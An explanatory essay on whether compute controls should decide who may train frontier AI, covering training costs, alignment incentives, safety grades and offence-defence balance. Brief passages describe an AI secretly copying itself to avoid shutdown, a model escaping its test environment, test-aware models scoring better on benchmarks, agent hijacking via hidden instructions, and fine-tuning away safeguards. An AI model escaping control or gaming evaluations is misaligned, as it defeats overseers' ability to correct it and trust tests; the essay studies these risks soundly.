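# Who May Train Frontier AI: Computing Power, Alignment and the Case for Control

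## Training compute, alignment and the argument in brief

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. A small number of companies build them, using very large collections of specialised chips, and who else should be free to do so is now a question in AI policy. Some researchers hold that making AI systems safe by design will not settle this question, because a safety method has no effect on a system whose builders don't use it. They want a national or international authority to decide which developers may train the most capable models. They propose doing this through computing power, or compute, because training at the frontier takes so many chips that control over the chips might amount to control over the training.

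### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, in practice a very long list of numbers (parameters, or weights) that determine what output a computer produces from a given input. An algorithm sets these numbers during training, rather than a person writing them by hand. Developers first gather and clean an enormous body of text, code and images, and cut the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each batch of predictions the algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge of language and the world but is not yet trained for a particular task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, says that pretraining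 takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

In the next stage, post-training, developers may train the base model further on chosen examples, and they use reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a scoring procedure rewards some and penalises others, and the parameters change to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), writing as chief science officer of the developer Anthropic, describes post-training as the stage where models learn to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

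Reinforcement learning has taken on a larger role in frontier training relative to pretraining. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, attributes much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to multiplying pretraining by about a million, and says leading developers then turned to large amounts of reinforcement learning on top of a pretrained model. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, call the simulated tasks on which models practise central to frontier training, and cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year. Pretraining still matters. Kaplan's article shows pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falling over time at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

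A developer then joins the finished model to other software, such as a chat window and filters for harmful content, and decides who may use it. It can keep the model for its own staff, sell access over the internet, or release it as an open-weight model by publishing the parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. Release may come months after training, or never. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article on Kaplan's figures, Anthropic's charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026 that the company had not released by early December. Although a rule about release does not cover such models, they would be covered by a training licence, meaning official permission that a developer must obtain before the training run begins.

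Inference means running a finished model. When someone asks a question, the network computes the answer token by token, without changing its parameters. A single answer takes almost no compute compared with a training run, but models produce a great many answers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, judged that inference already used most AI compute. Inference also contributes more to what models can do than it once did, since newer "reasoning" systems perform better by working through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

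### The size of a training run

The usual measure of a training run is its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. (The speed of a chip is a different quantity, the number of such operations it performs per second.) For language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

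Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains where the 6 comes from. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The algorithm then works backwards, computing at each layer how the error depends on that layer's parameters and what error to pass to the layer before. Each of these calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four operations per parameter, making six in total. If developers run through the same data more than once, the total rises in proportion. Many current models divide their parameters into groups, or "experts", and use only some of them for any one token. For those models, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* notes, only the active parameters count.

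Take a model with a trillion (10^12) active parameters and 20 trillion (2 × 10^13) training tokens:

6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

A run of that size needs about 39,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a standard AI chip of recent years, working for 90 days. The H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second in the number format common in training. No large run sustains that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30 to 50 per cent, so 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second is a reasonable estimate. At that rate, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds.

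The figures are illustrative and describe no particular model, but they give a sense of scale. With only 10,000 H100s, the same run would last nearly a year. On Epoch AI's assumptions about servers and cooling, 39,000 H100s draw around 54 megawatts. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At those prices, the run costs between about $125 million and $250 million. A developer with faster chips needs fewer of them, so analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total speed. Inference takes far less compute. It needs only the forward pass, two operations per parameter per token, so the example model uses about 2 × 10^15 FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens. The training run uses as much compute as some 60 billion such answers.

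The figure of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP for 2026 is on the high side for at least one leading developer. The article in 机器之心 also reports a statement by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, that people tend to overestimate how much compute goes into its models. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including those that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, and many took far less.

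Outsiders seldom get such a direct statement, so they have to estimate training compute, either by counting operations as above or by multiplying the number of chips, training time, chip speed and utilisation. Epoch AI gives each estimate in its database a 90 per cent range, which extends a factor of three either way when the details are well known and a factor of about 31 when they are mostly guesswork. Its GPT-4 estimate has the wider range because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training duration.

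Two further cautions apply to the number. First, the rule of thumb fits pretraining much better than reinforcement learning, where the model must generate practice answers before they can be scored. This is mostly inference, which keeps chips much less busy, so a developer can occupy a great deal of hardware for comparatively few FLOP. Second, developers also use compute before the final run, on smaller trial runs, synthetic data and models they never release. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs accounted for about 10 per cent of spending on research compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12 per cent at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23 per cent at its competitor MiniMax. These are shares of money, with wide error margins, from only three companies, but they suggest that a developer reaching the frontier for the first time needs several times the compute used in the final run.

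### Alignment, and what it leaves out

Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, and also the research into how to do this. Training can produce an unaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, because developers can reward outputs but cannot write an aim directly into the system's parameters. A system that tries to be honest and one that tries to please whoever grades its answers may score equally well for a long time, until an honest answer displeases the grader.

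Misuse is a separate problem. If a criminal asks a model for working malware and gets it, the system has done what its user wanted, and the harm lies in the user's purpose. But if a company puts a model in charge of its servers and the model secretly copies itself elsewhere so that nobody can switch it off, it has done something neither the company nor the developer wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws a similar line, listing crime, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. It also lists unreliability under malfunctions, though this differs from loss of control. A model that invents a reference has failed at a task, which is no evidence that it has aims of its own.

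Alignment in this sense describes a relation between a system and the people who build it, so an aligned system is not necessarily good. A government that intended to oppress its population could use a perfectly aligned system to help it do so. Whether the builders should have such a system is a separate question.

### How compute became a subject of policy

For most of the 2010s, writers on AI policy mentioned computing power mainly as one reason for recent progress. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, was among the first to treat it as something a government might act on. He observed that hardware comes from a centralised industry, that it is easier to monitor than software and data, and that rules on it are harder to evade. He called it a "tangible point of control". He worried about surveillance, lost jobs, market power and rivalry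 between the United States and China, and said little about unaligned systems. He also warned that this point of control might not last, because new methods could reduce the need for compute, and dependence on scarce hardware would itself give researchers a reason to look for them.

*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) puts the increase in compute for leading systems at 350 million-fold in thirteen years. This growth was driven by scaling laws, the empirical pattern that a model's performance on its training task improves predictably as developers use more compute. Governments acted before there was much theory to guide them. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. A year later, a presidential order used the size of a training run to decide which developers had to report to the government,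 and European law also adopted this kind of threshold.

Sastry and colleagues set out the theory in a long paper in February 2024. They argue that compute is a useful means of control because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few firms make it. It could be used to see who is developing what, to steer resources towards some projects and away from others, and to enforce rules. For enforcement, they discuss schemes in which a risky training run could start only if several parties agreed. They also describe a proposal, already circulating in 2023, to require a licence for large amounts of AI compute. They recommended no single policy and disagreed about which mechanisms would be desirable. Several of them worked at OpenAI, and Heim, Anderljung and colleagues concede in a summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, that suspicion of bias towards AI developers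 is "healthy".

Later proposals go further towards deciding who may train. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which models its institutions on those of nuclear control, would authorise only frontier developers who submit to oversight to train potentially risky systems, and could make access to the newest chips depend on taking part. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes a more modest scheme in which companies would regularly report how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors would check the reports. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing policies assume various hardware controls are technically feasible without demonstrating that they are.

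### The argument in six premises

Few advocates bring together all the parts of the case for controlling who trains frontier models, and each part can be true or false independently of the others. A person might accept that unaligned systems are dangerous but doubt that anyone can control them through chips, or accept both points and still think the controls would do more harm than they prevent. In its strongest and plainest form, the case has six premises.

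1. **An alignment method protects only where developers use it.** If one developer learns to build frontier systems that reliably pursue the intended aims, a system that someone else builds without the method is no safer than before.

2. **One unaligned frontier system could do harm that others cannot contain.** The aligned systems in the world, and the people and institutions that rely on them, might fail to notice it or to stop it in time.

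3. **The risk depends on how many actors can train such systems.** Every additional frontier developer is another opportunity for somebody to neglect alignment, to get it wrong or to decide against it.

4. **Training frontier systems needs compute that is scarce and controllable.** An authority that can find the chips and decide who gets them can also decide who trains.

5. **This will last long enough to matter.** Better algorithms and cheaper chips will not bring frontier training within reach of many more actors before the limits have done their work.

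6. **Control does less harm than it prevents.** Limits on training would cost something in competition, openness and privacy, and would concentrate power in the hands of those who may train and those who grant permission. The premise is that these costs come to less than the harm averted.

If all six hold, then in addition to alignment research, some authority has to decide who may train frontier models, and it can enforce that decision through compute.

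## Why a working alignment method would not stop others building unaligned systems

The premise that an alignment method protects only where developers use it is close to a truism, but it is used here with a further assumption, that somebody able to train a frontier model would leave out a method that works. That assumption needs testing, because nearly every developer has its own reasons to want a system that does what the developer intended.

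### Three meanings of "alignment is not enough"

People who say that alignment is not enough often mean that nobody yet knows how to train a highly capable system and be confident about its aims. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, goes further, arguing that no general procedure can certify a system as aligned across open-ended conditions of use. Part of his case rests on a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every network of the most general kinds, whether it has a given alignment property over all possible inputs. He grants that this is a worst-case result, which leaves room for guarantees in restricted settings.

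As long as alignment is unsolved, the case for limiting training is simple. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing critic of AI development which Großmann quotes, wants all such work to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". Once someone solves the problem, this argument gives no reason to restrict a developer who would use the solution.

Some developers might not use an alignment method even if it worked. The argument for controlling training depends on this claim, because it would still hold after alignment was solved.

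"Not enough" can also mean that serious social harms would remain even if every system were aligned, because of the way many systems interact with one another and with human institutions.

People often cite evidence for one of these claims in support of another. When a leading laboratory's model breaks out of its test environment, the incident suggests that the laboratory has not solved alignment, but it is not evidence of whether a rival would adopt a solution.

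### Why a developer might leave out a known method

Even if a reliable alignment method were published, a developer might not know about it, or might know the paper but lack the practical skill to apply the method, and wrongly believe it had worked. The method might cost too much, or take so long that a developer several months behind its rivals puts it off until the next model. A developer might also believe the danger is imaginary, or want to do something the method would prevent.

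Companies' behaviour in 2026 illustrates some of these reasons. One is disagreement about the risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks, describes the leaders of the French developer Mistral as consistently playing down the risks of frontier AI and offering no strategy for controlling it. It also records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger limits, with some citing what competitors might do.

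Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development in 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But they attached the condition that other well-resourced developers, including those in the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms that each could verify. These companies know the safety methods as well as anyone does, yet they are unwilling to bear the delay alone. Formal models of AI races are built around this pressure against slowing down alone.

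Malice probably leads to many misused systems but few unaligned ones. A criminal group or an aggressive government usually wants a system that obeys it, so alignment is as useful to it as to an honest company. Only a builder who wanted a system outside anyone's control, or who did not care, would deliberately leave alignment out, and such builders are presumably rare.

### The alignment tax

Cost and haste both come under the alignment tax, researchers' term for the extra cost, delay or lost performance that a developer accepts to align a system. According to Wiktionary's *alignment tax*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the term in a talk in August 2019 and credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* summarises Christiano's two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to get developers to accept it, by persuading them individually or helping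 them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, through research that makes alignment less burdensome or favours the kinds of system that are easiest to align.

A little algebra shows when a developer would pay. Let T be the full cost of the method, including delay, and g the extra profit from a product that works better because of it. Let Δp be the amount by which the method lowers the probability of a catastrophe, and h the part of the damage that would fall on the developer. A developer that cares only about money uses the method if

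T < g + Δp × h

The world as a whole bears the full damage from a failure, H, which may be far larger than h, the developer's own loss. Suppose the method lowers the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. That reduction is worth $10 billion to the world. A company worth $100 billion can lose no more than $100 billion, so the reduction is worth at most $100 million to its owners. If the method costs $1 billion, they will reject it unless it also brings in more than $900 million of extra profit, even though it is worth ten times its cost to the world. These figures are invented, but H exceeds h whenever a failure could do more damage than the developer can pay for.

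The Alignment Forum's *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes. With the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all its usefulness, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. The tax can even be negative, when g is larger than T, and then a developer who thinks the risk is nonsense will still adopt the method for the profit. Cost and disagreement about the danger are no longer reasons to skip alignment, and haste is a much weaker one. Ignorance of the method should also become less common, since companies look for techniques that make money. If alignment research could drive the tax below zero and keep it there, few would still build unaligned systems apart from some careless or destructive developers.

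An alignment method that puts developers at almost no disadvantage with one generation of models may put them at a large one with the next. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) separate how hard a method is to carry out (implementation competitiveness) from how well the resulting system performs against others (performance competitiveness). They propose having a language model predict what careful human researchers would write, and never what another AI system would write. They expect this to add little overhead, because it resembles what developers already do. But it limits the model to tasks that some group of people could in principle perform, and above that level a developer who respects the restriction falls behind one who does not.

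The alignment tax also differs between developers. A laboratory that invented a method already has the staff and software to apply it, while a newcomer has to acquire both.

### Whether the market would spread it

The best argument against the premise is that something like a negative tax has already occurred. A base model, which has only been pretrained, is awkward to use because it continues text rather than answering questions. Alignment researchers developed training on human feedback, a kind of reinforcement learning that scores answers by people's preferences. It made models follow instructions, which customers wanted, and developers adopted it without any law requiring them to. In January 2023, Hubinger and colleagues described it as the method of choice for drawing out what language models can do. They also argue that followers are likely to copy a leader's training method, because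 once it has been shown to work, they have little reason to spend a fortune on a different one.

This is good evidence that alignment techniques can spread without anyone controlling who trains. It is weaker evidence that the techniques needed to prevent catastrophe would spread, because commercial pressure favours whatever customers notice. An assistant that ignores instructions one time in twenty loses customers within a week. But to be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in ten million tasks, a buyer would need to watch about 30 million tasks without a failure (roughly three divided by the failure rate), and few buyers will ever do so. Yet a system with that failure rate would fail about a hundred times a day if it performed a billion tasks daily. Großmann similarly argues that rare failures dominate the risk once systems operate at scale.

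More testing would not fully solve the problem either, because a system may behave differently when it is being tested. Großmann cites an experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on texts describing how evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that awareness of being tested can inflate the scores. If buyers cannot tell a system with strong assurance against rare failures from one that only tests well, a developer who pays for that assurance cannot charge them for it.

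Hubinger and colleagues see a similar limit to their own argument about copying. Followers will copy how a model is trained because experimenting with training is so expensive. But using a finished model in a new and less careful way costs almost nothing, so followers are under little pressure to copy how others use theirs.

The popularity of DeepSeek's models suggests that weak safeguards are no great obstacle to adoption. In 2025 a US government evaluation found that the Chinese developer's models were much easier to subvert than American ones, yet their downloads had risen by more than 1,000 per cent since January of that year, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. This evidence is not conclusive, because most of the growth came before the findings were public, and free models attract people who would never have paid for a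 safer one.

Developers have some commercial reasons to prevent severe failures, including liability, bad publicity and the fear of strict regulation. These reasons increase h in the inequality above. Governments could increase it further by making developers liable for more of the damage, which would not require anyone to decide who may train. But extra liability adds no incentive once a company already stands to lose everything it has.

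### How unevenly developers apply safety methods

The fullest comparison of developers is the summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents, benchmark results and a 35-question survey, and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew, against fixed standards rather than against one another, and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is an average on the American grading scale, where 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F.

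| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 (score) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | D- | F | No |
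| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

Existential safety here means preparation for extreme risks from future systems, including plans and research for keeping control of them. Grades for it were also low in the previous edition, in which Meta, DeepSeek and xAI earned some of the worst grades possible, as Kulp (2025) reported in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*. The best grade in 2026 was a D+, however, so this column is at least as much evidence that the problem is unsolved as that developers are applying a solution unevenly.

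The grades for safety frameworks are more revealing. A safety framework is a company's published account of which risks it looks for, what level of danger triggers a response and who decides. Writing one is fairly cheap and takes no scientific breakthrough, and a company can copy much of it from a rival's website. The grades still ranged from B- to F, and four capable developers, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, had published no framework. The index also found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

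The index has weaknesses that matter here. It rewards disclosure, even counting a reply to its own survey as an indicator, and the Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot easily tell a secretive company from a careless one. The Chinese companies work under national regulations that require less public documentation of this kind. The grades measure what companies do, so a low grade does not show that a company's models have unintended aims.

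In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, found that DeepSeek's models were far more susceptible to agent hijacking than leading American ones. In such an attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, and the agent carries them out instead of its user's task.

In 2026 CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability matched that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop working cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models' safeguards did. But GLM-5.2 appeared to resist hijacking and attempts to talk it out of its safeguards better than other Chinese open-weight models, which is some evidence that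 protective techniques spread.

Results for Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, are harder to interpret. TechInformed reports that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations during the evaluation. But the American models in that comparison had their outer safeguards switched off, so the test compared what the models could do and cannot show whose protections were better. CAISI calls the results preliminary. More recently, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst.

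Most of these tests measure resistance to misuse, and even a hijacking starts with an attacker. They do not measure how many frontier systems pursue aims of their own. They do show that developers take very different amounts of care, so developers would probably also differ in whether they adopt a costly alignment method.

The premise, as usually stated, leaves out open-weight models. A developer may apply a safety method faithfully and publish the model's weights, and somebody else may then undo the method's effects. CAISI notes that users who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. A small amount of further training can overwrite the behaviour that safety training produced, and Großmann cites work by Dev and colleagues showing that this is much easier than making the same model more capable in biology. People who could never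 afford to train a frontier model can therefore remove the protections from an open-weight one. Limits on who may train models do not address this unless they also set conditions on what permitted developers may publish.

### Alignment in the service of harmful aims

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) warns that developers who do use a working alignment method could also pose a risk. The paper considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI superior to people in virtually every cognitive capacity. It argues that an unaligned AGI may take power from humanity, because power helps with almost any goal, but that an aligned AGI would give the same power to whoever directs it. A dictator could carry out a long plan with an obedient AGI, but not with one that pursued aims of its own.

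They do not think this follows from the meaning of "alignment". Suppose a system serves the goals of a group, A. People outside A are in danger because the system gives their interests no weight. But if A includes everyone whose interests matter morally, nobody is outside it, and the logical argument fails. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to seize power but still be of little use for a complicated crime.

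Their case for a tradeoff rests instead on how existing techniques work. Training on feedback makes a model more helpful and honest, which also makes it a better source of dangerous information whenever its training to refuse fails. Representation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, can make the model more or less honest, depending on who applies it. The researchers who introduced constitutional AI, which trains a model on feedback from another model guided by written principles, acknowledged that the method also makes it easier to "train pernicious systems". Many safety researchers want systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct their goals after training, but this would also let anyone who gains control of such a system change its goals.

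Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative and concede that they examined only a few techniques in a young field. The tradeoff also has exceptions, such as research on robustness, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when someone tries to manipulate it and does not obviously help wrongdoers. Still, the argument weakens the hope that publishing a good alignment method and letting the market spread it would be enough. As the method spreads, more builders can make a powerful system do exactly what they want, including those who want to cause harm.

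This supports some control over who trains, but for a different reason from the original premise, because here the danger comes from the builders of aligned systems. It also makes choosing who may build more dangerous. On this view, an authority that allowed only a few to train, and made sure their systems were aligned, would give those few the power that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung fear. They put more hope in measures that lower both risks together, such as less racing between developers, outside risk assessments, and clear liability for harm.

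### Harms that would remain if every system were aligned

Finally, Großmann argues that serious harm could follow even if every developer used the method and nobody had bad intentions, because alignment is a property of a single system, while many harms arise from interactions among systems, people and institutions.

One of his examples is software that tells police where to patrol. More patrols in a district lead to more recorded crime there, the software learns from those records, and it sends still more patrols. Ensign and colleagues showed in 2018 that this loop can keep reinforcing itself even when the records are accurate for every place the police visit. In another example, public bodies that invite comments or applications rely on the time each one takes to write to keep the number manageable. AI can cut that time so much that submissions overwhelm the office, even if none of them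 is improper.

Groups of AI systems may also behave worse than their members. Shen and colleagues (2026) compared single models with organisations of several models, using models that Anthropic had trained to follow a written set of ethical principles. The organisations did better at reaching business goals and worse on the ethical criteria. Großmann concludes that alignment does not "compose", meaning that aligned parts do not guarantee an aligned whole. He admits that none of the studies he cites established that the individual systems were perfectly aligned, so part of the effect may come from faults they already had.

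One objection is that alignment research is meant to prevent catastrophes, not every bad effect of a technology. Großmann answers that this assumes people can identify catastrophic risks in advance, even though small changes in a complex society can have large and unexpected effects. That is a reason for caution, but his examples are of serious, mostly reparable harms, and they do not show that a world of aligned systems would probably end in disaster.

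Even if Großmann is right about the scale, controlling who trains would do little about harms of this kind. If only one developer had permission to train, and its systems were perfectly aligned, it could still sell any number of copies. Police forces would still feed their own records back into the software, and cheap applications would still pile up in public offices. If anything, a quirk in that developer's model would appear in every copy at once. Having fewer developers might slow progress and give institutions longer to adapt, but the harms depend on how many copies are in use and what they are used for. Großmann recommends monitoring the effects of AI after deployment, holding those who deploy it accountable, and making institutions more resilient. A government could do all of that without restricting who may train.

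## Whether one unaligned system is enough for catastrophe

Developers differ so much in the care they take that one of them will probably eventually train a frontier system with aims of its own. How much harm this does depends on how well others can respond. People already live with faulty software, criminal gangs and hostile governments because others usually notice, limit and repair the harm. If aligned AI systems and the people using them could do the same with an unaligned system, wide access to frontier training would be tolerable even with some careless developers. Otherwise, one careless developer could cause a catastrophe even if all the others were careful.

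The Machine Intelligence Research Institute takes the more pessimistic view. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, four of its researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) think humanity could probably survive the cyberattacks, biological weapons and wars that people might bring about using AI as a tool. But a superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, might permanently disempower humanity, leaving nobody able to correct the mistake. They conclude that a halt to developing it must cover every country. Whether one unaligned system could permanently disempower humanity depends on how strong it is compared with whatever opposes it, and on whether the means it uses favour attackers or defenders.

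### The balance of offence and defence

The balance of offence and defence is how much attackers must spend to do harm relative to how much defenders must spend to prevent or repair it. If every extra $1 million that criminals spend on breaking into banks forces the banks to spend another $10 million to stay equally safe, offence has the advantage, though rich banks may still be safe. A new AI tool that cut the banks' extra cost to $2 million would move the balance towards defence, but offence would still have the advantage.

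*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a reason to hope that aligned systems could contain an unaligned one. The developers that spend most on compute usually reach a new capability first, and have often moved further ahead by the time others reach it. They can use their better models to find vulnerabilities before weaker models exploit them. Where a better model no longer helps much, they can still run more copies.

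This advantage shrinks when a task has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress hardly matters, so smaller developers catch up. If the capability is a form of attack, a leader near the ceiling has little extra skill to defend with, and the outcome depends on whether the field favours attackers. Pilz and colleagues cite a review of military cases by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that the balance between attack and defence varied widely, with missiles probably favouring offence. The hope also assumes that the leaders' systems are aligned, since if the most capable system in the world is unaligned, the defenders are at a disadvantage.

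### Attacks on software

Software gives defenders a good chance. A flaw in a program is present in every copy, so one repair works for all of them, and the maker can send it to millions of machines at almost no cost. Defenders also know their own systems better than an outsider does.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan draw on the history of such repairs. For years, programs called fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, have found far more flaws than any human could. Anyone, including attackers, could download them, yet they became core defensive tools. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were rough. When malicious programs first spread through networks, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping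 sites and search engines.

The weak point is installation. Suppose a software maker releases a patch on the day it learns of a flaw, an attacker's AI tool can exploit the flaw a day later, and a hospital takes 60 days to install the patch. The hospital is open to attack for 59 days, and no improvement in the maker's AI would shorten that period.

In September 2026, Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, warned that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders could. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that software makers had by then been issuing patches at record rates for months, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. The position was much the same at the start of November, when the centre's chief executive,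 Richard Horne, said that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Horne nevertheless expected far more incidents, because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws at scale, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

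On 24 November the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using software that security teams had designed to test their own defences, and running it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency found these tools faster and more thorough than human attackers, and cheap to run at scale. But the tools exploited no new kinds of weakness and were noisy enough for defenders to detect easily, and standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

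A week later, it emerged that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, in which the testers had planted no flaw. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to expose less to the internet and to install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

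The attacks are weak evidence about an autonomous unaligned system, because people chose the targets and the AI did what its operators wanted. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient without changing their goals much, whereas an unaligned system would be a new actor with its own goals. Being noticed matters less to a criminal who attacks thousands of targets than to a system that has to avoid detection to keep running. The figures also come from attacks that defenders noticed, and the NCSC warns that later tools may be stealthier.

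The attacks show that many organisations leave known weaknesses open long after a fix is available, so an unaligned system would not need to invent a new form of attack to get into a large number of machines. Keeping control of those machines would be harder once people started looking for the system, and the NCSC's evidence does not cover that.

Some incidents from the summer come closer to this case. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. But these models were being tested on their hacking skills, and reaching a real system does not show that a model had a lasting aim of its own or would have resisted a shutdown.

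### Engineered disease

Defence against an engineered disease is slow and physical. A vaccine needs development, trials, factories and people to give the injections. If cases double every three days, a month's delay in the response lets an outbreak grow about a thousandfold. A lead in AI may not help much. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable model for predicting protein behaviour might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model had helped to design.

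The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares two imaginary technologies that each take five semi-skilled people a year to use. One produces a single small nuclear device, and most cities would probably survive if this technology became widely available. The other produces a disease that can kill billions from a single release. If that technology became widely available, Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably last no more than a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

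Kapoor and Narayanan answer that the attacker's work is physical too. An attack requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that people don't acquire by reading, and authorities can intervene at each of these points without restricting AI. For example, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA more thoroughly and track dangerous materials. An unaligned system would face the same obstacles, and would also have to hire, deceive or coerce people, or gain control of automated equipment. These barriers are substantial, but nearly all of them come before a disease is released. A defender who misses the preparations is left with the slow methods, so a single failure can matter far more than it does in software.

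### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom generalises from cases of this kind. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do moderate harm or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop every small group from breaking the law, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake. Motives also vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation means an event at least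 as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half for over a decade.

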